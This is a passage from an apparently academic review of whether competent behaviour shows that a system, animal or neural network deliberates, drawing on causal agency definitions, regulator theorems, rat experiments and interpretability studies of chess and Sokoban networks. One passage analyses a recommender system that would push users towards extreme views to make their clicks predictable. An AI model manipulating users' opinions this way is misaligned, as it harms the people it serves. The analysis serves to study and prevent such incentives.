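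The backward arrow therefore summarises what the learner found out in earlier rounds. If the casino secretly changes the payout rule tonight, the change can't affect which lever the learner pulled this morning. People can often adapt without earlier rounds. Tamsin, for example, can adapt as soon as her friend tells her about the holes.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) gives a general method for deriving such a graph from a model of the learning process. The method requires the policy to have settled. Someone who constantly changes his mind isn't consistently pursuing any one goal, so it makes more sense to model his behaviour as an ordinary variable. But an agent also has to adapt to its surroundings, so its behaviour must change neither too quickly nor too slowly.

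### Adapting without deliberating

Two mice could pass all of these tests in different ways. One learns how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is, then works out which way to go. The other tries both directions and repeats whichever has led to cheese more often. Given enough runs, both will change direction whenever (2p − 1)(2q − 1) changes sign.

On the deliberative account, only the first mouse is an agent, because the second never predicts the effects of its choice. Kenton and colleagues' definition counts both, because it concerns how behaviour depends on its effects and doesn't require the animal to represent options, predict their results or compare them. Passing the test is therefore evidence of deliberation but not proof, unless adapting well enough requires an internal model, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does.

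Someone who deliberates can also fail the test. A woman who doesn't believe her friend about the holes in her umbrella will keep taking it, even though she compares her options carefully every morning.

The speed of adaptation is another clue. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take thousands of years to grow thicker fur. Similarly, the first mouse could change direction as soon as it saw someone move the cheese, whereas the second would need several failed runs. An experiment that measured only their final policies would not detect this difference.

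*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related objection to Kenton and colleagues and others who model agents from the outside: predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining the mechanism that causes it. The objection is fair on the deliberative account, which requires the comparison itself to cause the action. But the experiments go beyond prediction by establishing that the cheese rule is a cause of the mouse's policy, though they don't show how the rule affects the policy.

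### How much goal-directedness is in the model?

Any behaviour is a best response to *some* goal. Even a rock maximises its utility if it is indifferent to everything, since all outcomes are then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a *non-trivial* agent as one that also behaves differently after some change to the other mechanisms. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' mechanisms respond to anything.

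*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Given a utility function, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. A system scores highly if one of these policies predicts its behaviour well. Roughly, the score measures how unlikely the system would be to reach its level of success by accident. If the utility function rewards reaching cheese, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores highly, because it would be unlikely to fail so consistently by accident. Someone might reasonably want to give that mouse a negative score.

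*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, whether researchers look for goals in a system's behaviour or in its internal states. On this view, to call a system goal-directed is only to report how well a formal model fits it. This seems too strong for adaptation. Once an experimenter has chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves. The argument is more convincing about *which* goal the mouse has. If the cheese always comes with its smell, the results fit both a mouse that wants to eat the cheese and one that just likes the smell.

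### Can anyone run the experiment?

To use the algorithms on a real animal, an experimenter has to decide which variables are mechanisms. A person's tendency to blink when something flies towards her face could be a policy or just part of how her body works, and the definition doesn't settle which. If the experiment is run repeatedly, whatever stays the same from run to run can naturally count as a mechanism, but this doesn't help with a choice that someone makes only once.

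People also change their policies too quickly for the distinction to be clear. If Tamsin opens her umbrella and finds it full of holes, she may immediately decide to buy another. Her friend intended the holes as a post-policy intervention, but Tamsin adapted to them within a single run.

Another objection is that a mouse can't respond to the slip rule itself, only to what it has learned about the ice. Critics of the definition have therefore argued that the arrows should go from what happens in each run to the mouse's beliefs, and from those beliefs to its policy. Kenton and colleagues' graph leaves out these steps, just as it leaves out the earlier rounds with the slot machines. The omission doesn't matter when testing whether the mouse adapts, but a defender of the deliberative account would look to the mouse's beliefs for predictions.

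Imagining the experiment can expose a mistake even when nobody can run it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends articles. If its goal is to get clicks, it may push people towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. To prevent this, other researchers had proposed scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. On an ordinary causal graph, changing someone's opinions has no effect on this score, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

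But suppose the designers built the model of the user from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, those clicks would have been different, and so would the model, the scores and the system's policy. The system would therefore adapt to how it changes people's opinions, which is what the designers wanted to prevent. If they had built the model independently of those reactions, this path wouldn't exist. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms differ.

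## Whether competent behaviour proves an internal model or search

The mouse that predicts and the mouse that repeats whatever has worked both change direction when the experimenter moves the cheese. A harder task might distinguish them. If a mouse could see each of a thousand new mazes once from above and then run straight to the cheese, it would be hard to believe it was only repeating what had worked before.

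In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Researchers in agent foundations call this the *agent structure problem*. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a short page by a research group in the field, states the hoped-for answer as a conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. If the conjecture is true, an observer could use an AI system's performance to work out the minimum degree to which it is an agent. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

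### What would count as an answer

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes a structure with three parts: a world model, a planning module that finds possible actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that picks out the preferred outcome. Together these are very close to a part that deliberates. The post defines agent-like behaviour as steering the world towards a narrow target in many different environments.

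The variety matters because a simple trick can solve a narrow range of problems. For example, a robot that keeps to the left-hand wall will always reach the end of a maze without loops. The post's aim is a formula for the least agent structure a system could have, given its program length, running time and performance. But nobody has yet defined "amount of agent structure" precisely enough to prove or refute anything about it.

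To succeed in environments that call for different actions, a system must respond to information, but this doesn't prove that it has an internal model. A sprinkler timer with a moisture sensor responds differently to wet and dry weeks without predicting anything. The companion page *Agent* argues informally that success in different environments does require some kind of model, because actions that help in one environment will do harm in some other, so the system must use what it observes to tell which one it is in.

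In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) sets a stricter standard by requiring the search process and the world model to be distinct subsystems, each connected to the rest of the system only through a narrow channel. For the search process, a goal goes in through this channel and a plan comes out. Wentworth would give "zero credit" to a theorem showing only that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts.

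### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, study regulators, which counteract disturbances to keep an outcome steady. The state of the system, S, and the regulator's action, R, together determine an outcome, Z. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

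H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Suppose a caretaker heats a hall on cold days but not on mild ones, and half the days are cold. The hall is always comfortable, so the entropy is 0. If he forgets the heating on a quarter of the cold days, the hall is chilly on 1/8 of all days, and the entropy rises to about 0.54 bits.

The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes got different outcomes from the same state, as the forgetful caretaker does on cold days, it could lower the entropy by always aiming for whichever of those outcomes is more common overall, so it wouldn't be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it loses nothing by always taking the same action. The simplest optimal regulator thus has a rule R = h(S) that gives one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model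 of the system. They infer that a brain, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

That inference relies on a very weak sense of "model". A switch with no representation of the hall could follow the caretaker's rule, "heating on if cold, off if mild". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copied the system's state to its output would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly. Wentworth shows how to drop that assumption, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. But the regulator still only has to be *equivalent* to one that works out the state and then acts on it. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models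 even in their sense, because they are needlessly complex. An example is a caretaker who tosses a coin to decide which of two identical boilers to light.

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose the woman who walks or takes the bus reads several weather forecasts in the evening and wants to remember as little as possible. If the bus always has a 0.2 chance of being late, she only has to remember whether the chance of rain is above 0.6, the point at which her two options tie. If the bus company instead announces a different chance of delay, b, each morning, her options tie when the chance of rain is 0.5 + 0.5b. For any two chances of rain between 0.5 and 1, some announcement would make her walk in one case and take the bus in the other, so she has to remember the exact chance of rain.

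The general result applies to a regulator that makes optimal decisions, receives information at more than one time, and stores no more than it needs. The later information must also be able to present enough different problems that any difference in the regulator's beliefs could matter. The regulator's memory must then encode exactly the probabilities that the earlier information supports. The original theorem did not establish this claim about what is inside the regulator. Real animals, however, don't decide optimally or use the least possible memory. The result also doesn't show what the woman does with her number in the morning.

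### A model for every doorstop

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, without extra assumptions about optimality or simplicity. Regulating here means keeping the regulator and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 18. At the start of each minute, the room is therefore at 18, 19 or 20 degrees if the heater is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can treat "on" as the thermostat's belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as its belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. When the sensor reads 21, the thermostat changes from the first belief to the second.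 The new belief is consistent with the reading but does not record the exact temperature.

The construction works for any regulator. Virgo and colleagues take a set of combined states of the regulator and its surroundings that the system never leaves once it is in it. Each internal state of the regulator stands for the belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in that set. Because the system never leaves the set, these beliefs always change consistently.

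A doorstop is a good regulator of an open door, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also emphasise that the observer chooses what to treat as the regulator, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The doorstop does not meet the requirements of the deliberative account because it makes no predictions that cause its action.

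### Recovering a model from choices

The most demanding results concern systems that do well after many different changes to their surroundings. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an experimenter can reconstruct a causal model of the surroundings from such a system's choices.

Suppose Tamsin loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet. She should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 1/4. An experimenter who doesn't know the natural chance of rain, p, tells her that a machine will make it rain with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then m + (1 − m)p. He raises m and finds that she starts taking the umbrella at m = 1/6, so 1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/4 and p is 0.1. By repeating this while forcing the sky to be clear or cloudy, he can also work out how rain depends on clouds.

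Richens and Everitt prove that, with enough experiments of this kind, he can recover the causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects her utility. This holds for almost all decision problems in which changes to the surroundings can alter the best choice. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average. If her choices are slightly worse than optimal, he recovers an approximate model, though he may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for approximately optimal choices.

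The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the surroundings. Tamsin's umbrella doesn't change the weather, and the theorem takes as given how her choice and the weather combine to determine her utility. It excludes a mouse moving through a maze, because the mouse's position depends on what it does. The experimenter therefore recovers a model of the weather, whereas the deliberative account is about predicting the effects of *actions*.

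The information he recovers also may not have been in the agent before the experiment. If he lets a trial-and-error learner practise for as many days as it needs after each change, it will find the best policy every time, and he can reconstruct the causal model from those policies. But the learner found them by trying actions and getting wet during the experiment. He can conclude that an agent had a causal model all along only if he knows that it worked out each new policy from what it already knew and a description of the change.

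Adlam and colleagues cite another theorem, proved in 2025 by Jonathan Richens and others. Any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in a complex environment must in effect have an accurate predictive model of that environment, however the system was built. The early steps of a long task usually change the situation for later ones, so this result comes closer to what the deliberative account needs. But a system could have such a model "in effect" without consulting it when it acts.

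### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for evidence of a model in a single run. He measures how complicated a record is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A record of temperatures might need a much shorter program if the room is well regulated than if it is unheated. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the program. Ruffini says a regulator contains a model of the world if the two share information, meaning that knowing the regulator would shorten the description of the world. Let M be the number of bits this saves.

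He proves that, given the record with the regulator switched on, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 400, the limit for a pair with M = 390 is about a thousand times lower than the limit for a pair with M = 400. Ruffini concludes that a regulator that makes a large difference very probably carries information about the world.

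This conclusion seems too strong. Imagine a machine with complicated output and a brick that holds down its stop button. With the brick in place, the record is a row of zeros, so Δ is large. But M is tiny, because a brick is too simple to share much information with anything. The brick and the machine are an improbable pair by Ruffini's measure, but so is every pair whose machine is complicated enough to have produced the record made without the brick, even if the regulator is a complete copy of the machine. Once we have seen both records, the theorem gives us no reason to prefer the copy to the brick.

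Ruffini says that a regulator behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and that its policy is the way its outputs depend on its inputs, so any deterministic regulator has one. He doesn't claim that the regulator contains a separate planner or solves an optimisation problem.

### A model without a comparison

Even a perfect model wouldn't make something a deliberator, since it also has to use the model to compare options. In the bus example, the woman can work out the expected utility of walking, 5 − 10r, and of the bus, −5b, and pick the larger. Or she can follow the rule

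walk if r < 0.5 + 0.5b.

The two methods always lead to the same action. But someone who follows the rule never works out what either option is worth, and she could follow it without knowing what r and b stand for. An experimenter who watched her choices and knew her preferences could still infer the chance of rain she was using.

Like the rules of Drescher's situation-action machines, this rule fails when something it doesn't mention changes. If she starts to mind being late twice as much, valuing it at −10 instead of −5, then when b is 0.2 her options tie at a 0.7 chance of rain instead of 0.6, and she needs a new rule.

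Models and plans can also be hard to separate inside a system that does use predictions. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post describes a program that starts with a plan and keeps improving it using sampled world models. It never stores a best model or a probability for each model, but it should eventually reach the same plan as a program that does. It would generally need more computation, and the commenter wonders whether the most efficient programs must keep modelling and planning separate. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar overlap in brains, where the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process the senses.

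Tangled parts are a problem for Wentworth's conjecture but not necessarily for the deliberative account, which allows the whole system to be the deliberating part. Wentworth also says that a system might search for a plan without listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences. Proof that a system contains search in his sense would therefore not show that it compares options, as the deliberative account requires.

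### The lookup table

A system could in principle do without models or rules by storing the right action for every situation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine like this to argue that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour. His machine holds a conversation by looking up what has been said so far in a vast store of sensible conversations and giving the next line. Someone talking to it might be unable to tell it from an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

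The usual reply is that the table would be too big. If a situation consists of 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the bus drivers are on strike, the table needs 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. Every further feature doubles the number, and with 300 features the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. A table that also included past observations would grow in the same way with every step. Adlam and colleagues conclude that lookup tables are practical only in fairly simple environments.

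This shows that nobody could build the table, not that it couldn't exist. Its size is a problem because real systems have limited space and time, but competent behaviour could in principle come from a system with more of both. Even the 40-feature table may be possible to build. If each entry is a single bit, for walk or bus, the table would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a fast computer could fill it in. Block's argument needs only a possible machine, because it is about what intelligence *is*. On the deliberative account, as on Block's, the table would lack something, whatever it did.

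The reply is more useful for deciding whether an *actual* system deliberates. If a small system copes with far more situations than it could store, it isn't using a table. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses this idea in its search for a theorem by limiting the length of a system's program. We can also test the system in situations its designers didn't anticipate, since a table has no entry for them. Adlam and colleagues point out that a system with a table could still guess from similar entries, but that this works badly when features combine in unexpected ways. For instance, rain and a late bus might each be harmless alone, but not together at a bus stop with no shelter.

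Ruling out a table doesn't leave deliberation as the only alternative. Adlam and colleagues argue that a function that always picks the best action across many environments must contain something that predicts the outcome of each action. But the rule for walking replaces an endless table with one line, and it contains no such predictions. Their argument becomes more convincing as the range of situations grows. If the woman's preferences can change as well as the weather and the buses, the obvious short rule is to walk when

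(1 − r) × (value of a dry walk) + r × (value of a wet walk) > b × (value of being late),

and this *is* the comparison of expected utilities, with a punctual bus worth 0. Nobody has proved that the shortest rule must always look like this, and a rule can be short enough to use without being the shortest.

### Deliberating in advance

Some systems act on the results of earlier deliberation. On Sunday, the woman might work out what to do in each kind of weather, write it on a card and follow the card all week. On Tuesday she sees rain, reads "rain: bus" and takes the bus without comparing her options.

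On the deliberative account, she is still an agent on Tuesday, because she contains a deliberating part that selected her action two days earlier by its predicted effects. That part can also overrule the card, since she will think again if she hears that the drivers are on strike. A visitor who borrows the card and follows it blindly gets the same results in ordinary weather, but his choice relies on her predictions. The card makes no predictions, and neither would a table, even if a deliberator had filled in every entry.

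A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a more dramatic case. Someone discovers a serious flaw in a widely used operating system, writes a program to exploit it and schedules the program to run on his computer a day later. The computer then takes over machines all over the internet. From the outside, the computer seems to be steering a large part of the world, but it has no world model and makes no plans, because the programmer did the modelling and planning before the program ran.

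Cases like this suggest a weaker conjecture, that competent behaviour shows deliberation took place somewhere, either in the system or in its history. The same commenter's example of a computer that designs robots shows why even this may be too strong. Each robot follows a simple fixed program, such as going to a certain place and collecting material. One version of the computer sends out a batch of robots every day and bases the next batch on those that collected the most. A faster version learns to predict how well a robot program would do and searches for programs with good predicted results. Both could produce exactly the same robot, though only the second selects programs by their predicted effects, and we could not tell from the robot which computer designed it.

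Observers can learn more by changing the situation after the system has started to act. The attack on the internet stops once someone repairs the flaw it exploits, whereas an agent with a world model could look for another flaw. A programmer might have prepared other exploits in advance, but only for repairs he foresaw. The more unexpected repairs the attack survives, the more likely it is that something is still working out what to do.

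## Evidence of deliberation inside animals and trained networks

If an observer can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it is still working out what to do, they can sometimes look inside it. Researchers can read and alter every number in a neural network, and can record from some neurons in a rat's brain.

Suppose researchers could do this with the woman who walks or takes the bus. If she is deliberating, they should find a representation of where walking would lead, another of where the bus would lead, and something that compares the two. If they altered one of these representations, for instance by making the predicted walk drier, she should become more likely to walk. Finding only a representation of the bus ride wouldn't show that she is deliberating, because she might have already decided on the bus and be getting ready to catch it.

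The alteration matters because a brain or network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one fact, such as a future move, from internal activity. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyme in language models, therefore distinguishes places that contain information about a coming rhyme from "causally active" places. At a causally active place, swapping in activity from a run with a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes.

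### Rats that go off their food

Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group came to dislike one kind. Back at the lever, the rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that disliked the free ones. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

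No pellets arrived during the final test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now brought pellets they disliked. A rat that just repeated whatever had worked would have kept pressing, because pressing had only ever brought food it liked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter removes the effect of pressing by delivering pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. Rats whose pressing depends on its effects then press less, even though they still like the food. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar check, in which the experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it somewhere at random.

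Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. By then the rats had a *habit*, and the sight of the lever was enough to make them press. The experiment shows that an animal can make the same movement with or without predicting its outcome, though whether a habitual press is still the act of an agent is a separate question.

Devaluation is good evidence that a prediction affects an action. It is weaker evidence that the rat compares options, since a rat with one lever may represent only what pressing leads to. In later experiments with two levers and two foods, rats mostly pressed the lever for the food they still liked. That looks more like a choice between outcomes, though the rat's tendency to press each lever could also rise or fall separately, without any comparison.

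### Why habits are hard to produce in people

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them, as experimenters routinely do with rats. According to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), one earlier study had succeeded, but several groups then failed to replicate it.

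The 2023 study trained people through a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory. People who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation, as the rats had. But the keenest players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had trained more and won more rewards. This suggests that the number of repetitions isn't the only factor. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that brings out inflexible responses in about an hour. Its first experiment excluded around half of the participants. A small penalty for wrong responses cut this to about 30%, but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable.

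The failures don't show that people nearly always deliberate, because a person can pass the devaluation test without predicting anything. If an experimenter tells her that a picture of a banana no longer earns points, she can follow the rule "ignore bananas", just as the robot vacuum cleaner follows a rule to avoid clean floor.

### Looking down both arms of a maze

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called *place cells*, each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers who record enough of them can estimate the rat's location from which cells are firing.

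In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded such cells in rats running through mazes with T-shaped junctions. When a rat paused at a junction, the estimated position moved ahead of its body, first down one arm and then the other. These *sweeps* went forwards more than backwards, so they seemed to represent where the rat could go rather than where it had just been.

The sweeps are unusually direct evidence that an animal represents more than one option, but they don't show that the rat represents how good each option is. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* (2016) reports recordings from six rats on a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. Before the routes separated, the cells' activity indicated which route the rat would take. But the patterns for the two routes to the same goal were no more alike than expected by chance. A place cell might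 therefore represent "left, then right" without representing the food at the end. If the rat compares its options by what they lead to, some other part of its brain probably has to supply the values.

More recent recordings show further signs of the coming choice. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) studied rats in a maze whose two routes share a central stem. On one leg of the journey, about 38% of the cells recorded in one region of the hippocampus and 24% of those in the prefrontal cortex fired much more on one route than on the other. The researchers could use this activity to predict the rat's choice while it was still on the stem. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022), the cells active while a rat waited in a start box tended to match the paths it would take to and from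 buried food.

These findings show that a rat's brain represents its route in advance, but that would also happen if the rat had already decided. The sweeps that Johnson and Redish recorded are stronger evidence of deliberation because they covered the arm that the rat didn't take. But a recording can't show whether the rat would have turned the other way if a sweep had been different. Testing that would require altering the sweep.

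### Planning and repetition in the two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to distinguish people who plan from people who repeat whatever was rewarded. A player first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green second stage, and right to a yellow one. Each choice leads to its usual stage with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3 (*The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control*, 2020). At either second stage, the player makes another choice, which may win a reward. The chances of winning drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

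The informative trials are the ones with an unusual transition. Suppose the player goes left, lands on yellow by bad luck, and wins. If she repeats what has paid off, she will go left again. If she plans, she will go right, because that is the better way to get back to yellow. For instance, if she now thinks that yellow pays off with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, then

left: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46,

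right: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

Daw and colleagues found that people used both methods. Rewards made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been a usual one. Later studies also found a mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) estimates how much each method contributed to the choices of people with alcohol use disorder. The average was 0.63 on a scale from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure planning. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018) reviews the human studies and reports that a mixture usually explains people's choices better than either method alone.

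Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. A signal in the ventral striatum, a region researchers associate with learning from rewards, reflected both a planner's values and a repeater's, in the same proportions as the person's choices. They had expected it to reflect only the values a repeater would learn. The result counts against the view that one part of the brain plans and another repeats.

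The mixture has more than one explanation. A player who seems to repeat her first choice may have learned "left, then top" as a single sequence, an alternative that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines. She may also plan little because, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out, the original task barely rewards planning. A low score therefore needn't mean that someone can't plan.

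A high score isn't proof of planning. A player could make much the same choices without calculating what left and right are worth, by following the rule "after a win, press whichever button usually leads to the screen where I won".

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program with two main parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The program then plays the move it has explored most. The complete program compares predicted futures because its programmers wrote it to do so.

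Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. Given a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, and it could in principle rely on rules of thumb for recognizing good positions.

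The network processes a position in 15 layers, each with a separate list of numbers, or *activations*, for every square of the board. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates by moving to h4. A network that looked ahead might represent the rook's future move in the activations for h4 while choosing the knight's move to g6.

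They tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original. Copying the activations for the square of White's *next* move, such as h4, had a large effect in the middle layers, typically cutting the probability of the correct first move from about 50% to 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect on average.

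Some of this information travels through a single connection. *Attention heads* are components that move information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often moves it from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues set the number for that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million like it, the odds of the correct move fell to less than a quarter of their former value in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe to read White's next move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random settings.

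This is strong evidence that the network predicts its own later moves and uses the prediction. But Jenner and colleagues say they looked at one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. He also collected 609 puzzles in which the network is about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. When he disrupted the square of the first move in one line, the network became more likely to play the other. Disrupting the square of the third move often had the same effect, so the predicted continuation of each line affects the choice between them.

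The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 1, so lowering one raises the rest. Cruz's result could therefore come from a network that scores each line separately and weighs the scores against each other only at the end, without a component that compares two futures directly. That should still count as a comparison, because a person who works out the expected utility of walking and then of taking the bus also compares them only once she has both totals.

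Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, support this picture with a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler components that respond to recognisable features, such as a threat to the queen, and traced which of these affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate, 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to a different queen move. Lin and colleagues traced this split to the network giving too much weight to the defence around one pawn.

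Cruz says he can't definitively distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less here than it seems. If a pattern-matcher represents the consequences of each of two moves, and changes its choice when someone alters those consequences, it already does most of what the deliberative account requires.

### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

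The account also requires the comparison to cause the action. But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. They calculated which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong.

The network still looked ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved, and disrupting the future squares still had an effect. But the late layers favoured safe moves. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution, usually a sacrifice, with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues also gave the position after each move to the network's separate output for estimating who will win. It rated the position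 after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

They then pushed the network's activations in a direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

The network in these cases resembles the woman with a phobia of lifts, who may know that the lift is safe. In both, something predicts effects, but another influence determines the action. In many other puzzles, the same look-ahead does determine the network's move, so the network does sometimes select moves by their predicted effects. But the result shows that we can't infer that a system acts on a comparison just because it contains one.

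### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding success, without building in a world model or a search procedure. The network played as though it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

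Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a network of this type. For each square of the grid, they trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the probes' outputs form arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving.

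To test whether these arrows affect the network's choice of route, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the network takes the short route. They added activations that meant "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Boxes took the long route in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in only 4% to 34%.

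Changing the plan therefore changes what the network does for the rest of the level. The evidence that it *evaluates* plans is weaker and consists of examples. In one, the arrows first trace an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer route that works.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such a switch can happen. They studied another network of the same design and could read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means the player or a box will move from there in a particular direction.

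The network builds a plan by starting short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets, then extending them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative numbers into the channels, and these spread back along the path and erase the stretch that led to the dead end. When two stretches conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

This comes close to a mechanical description of deliberation. The competing stretches are alternatives, the rule for extending them encodes a prediction about where a push would move a box, and the suppression selects between them. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 channels, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. They also improved the mechanism by strengthening the rule that extends paths by a factor of 1.4, which let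 a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

The network selects a path by where it leads. It selects the stronger stretch because its numbers are bigger, and they are bigger largely because the stretch reaches a target and avoids walls. A sceptic could say that the network still hasn't worked out that this stretch is better. It doesn't calculate anything like an expected utility, but the account doesn't require it to.

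### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

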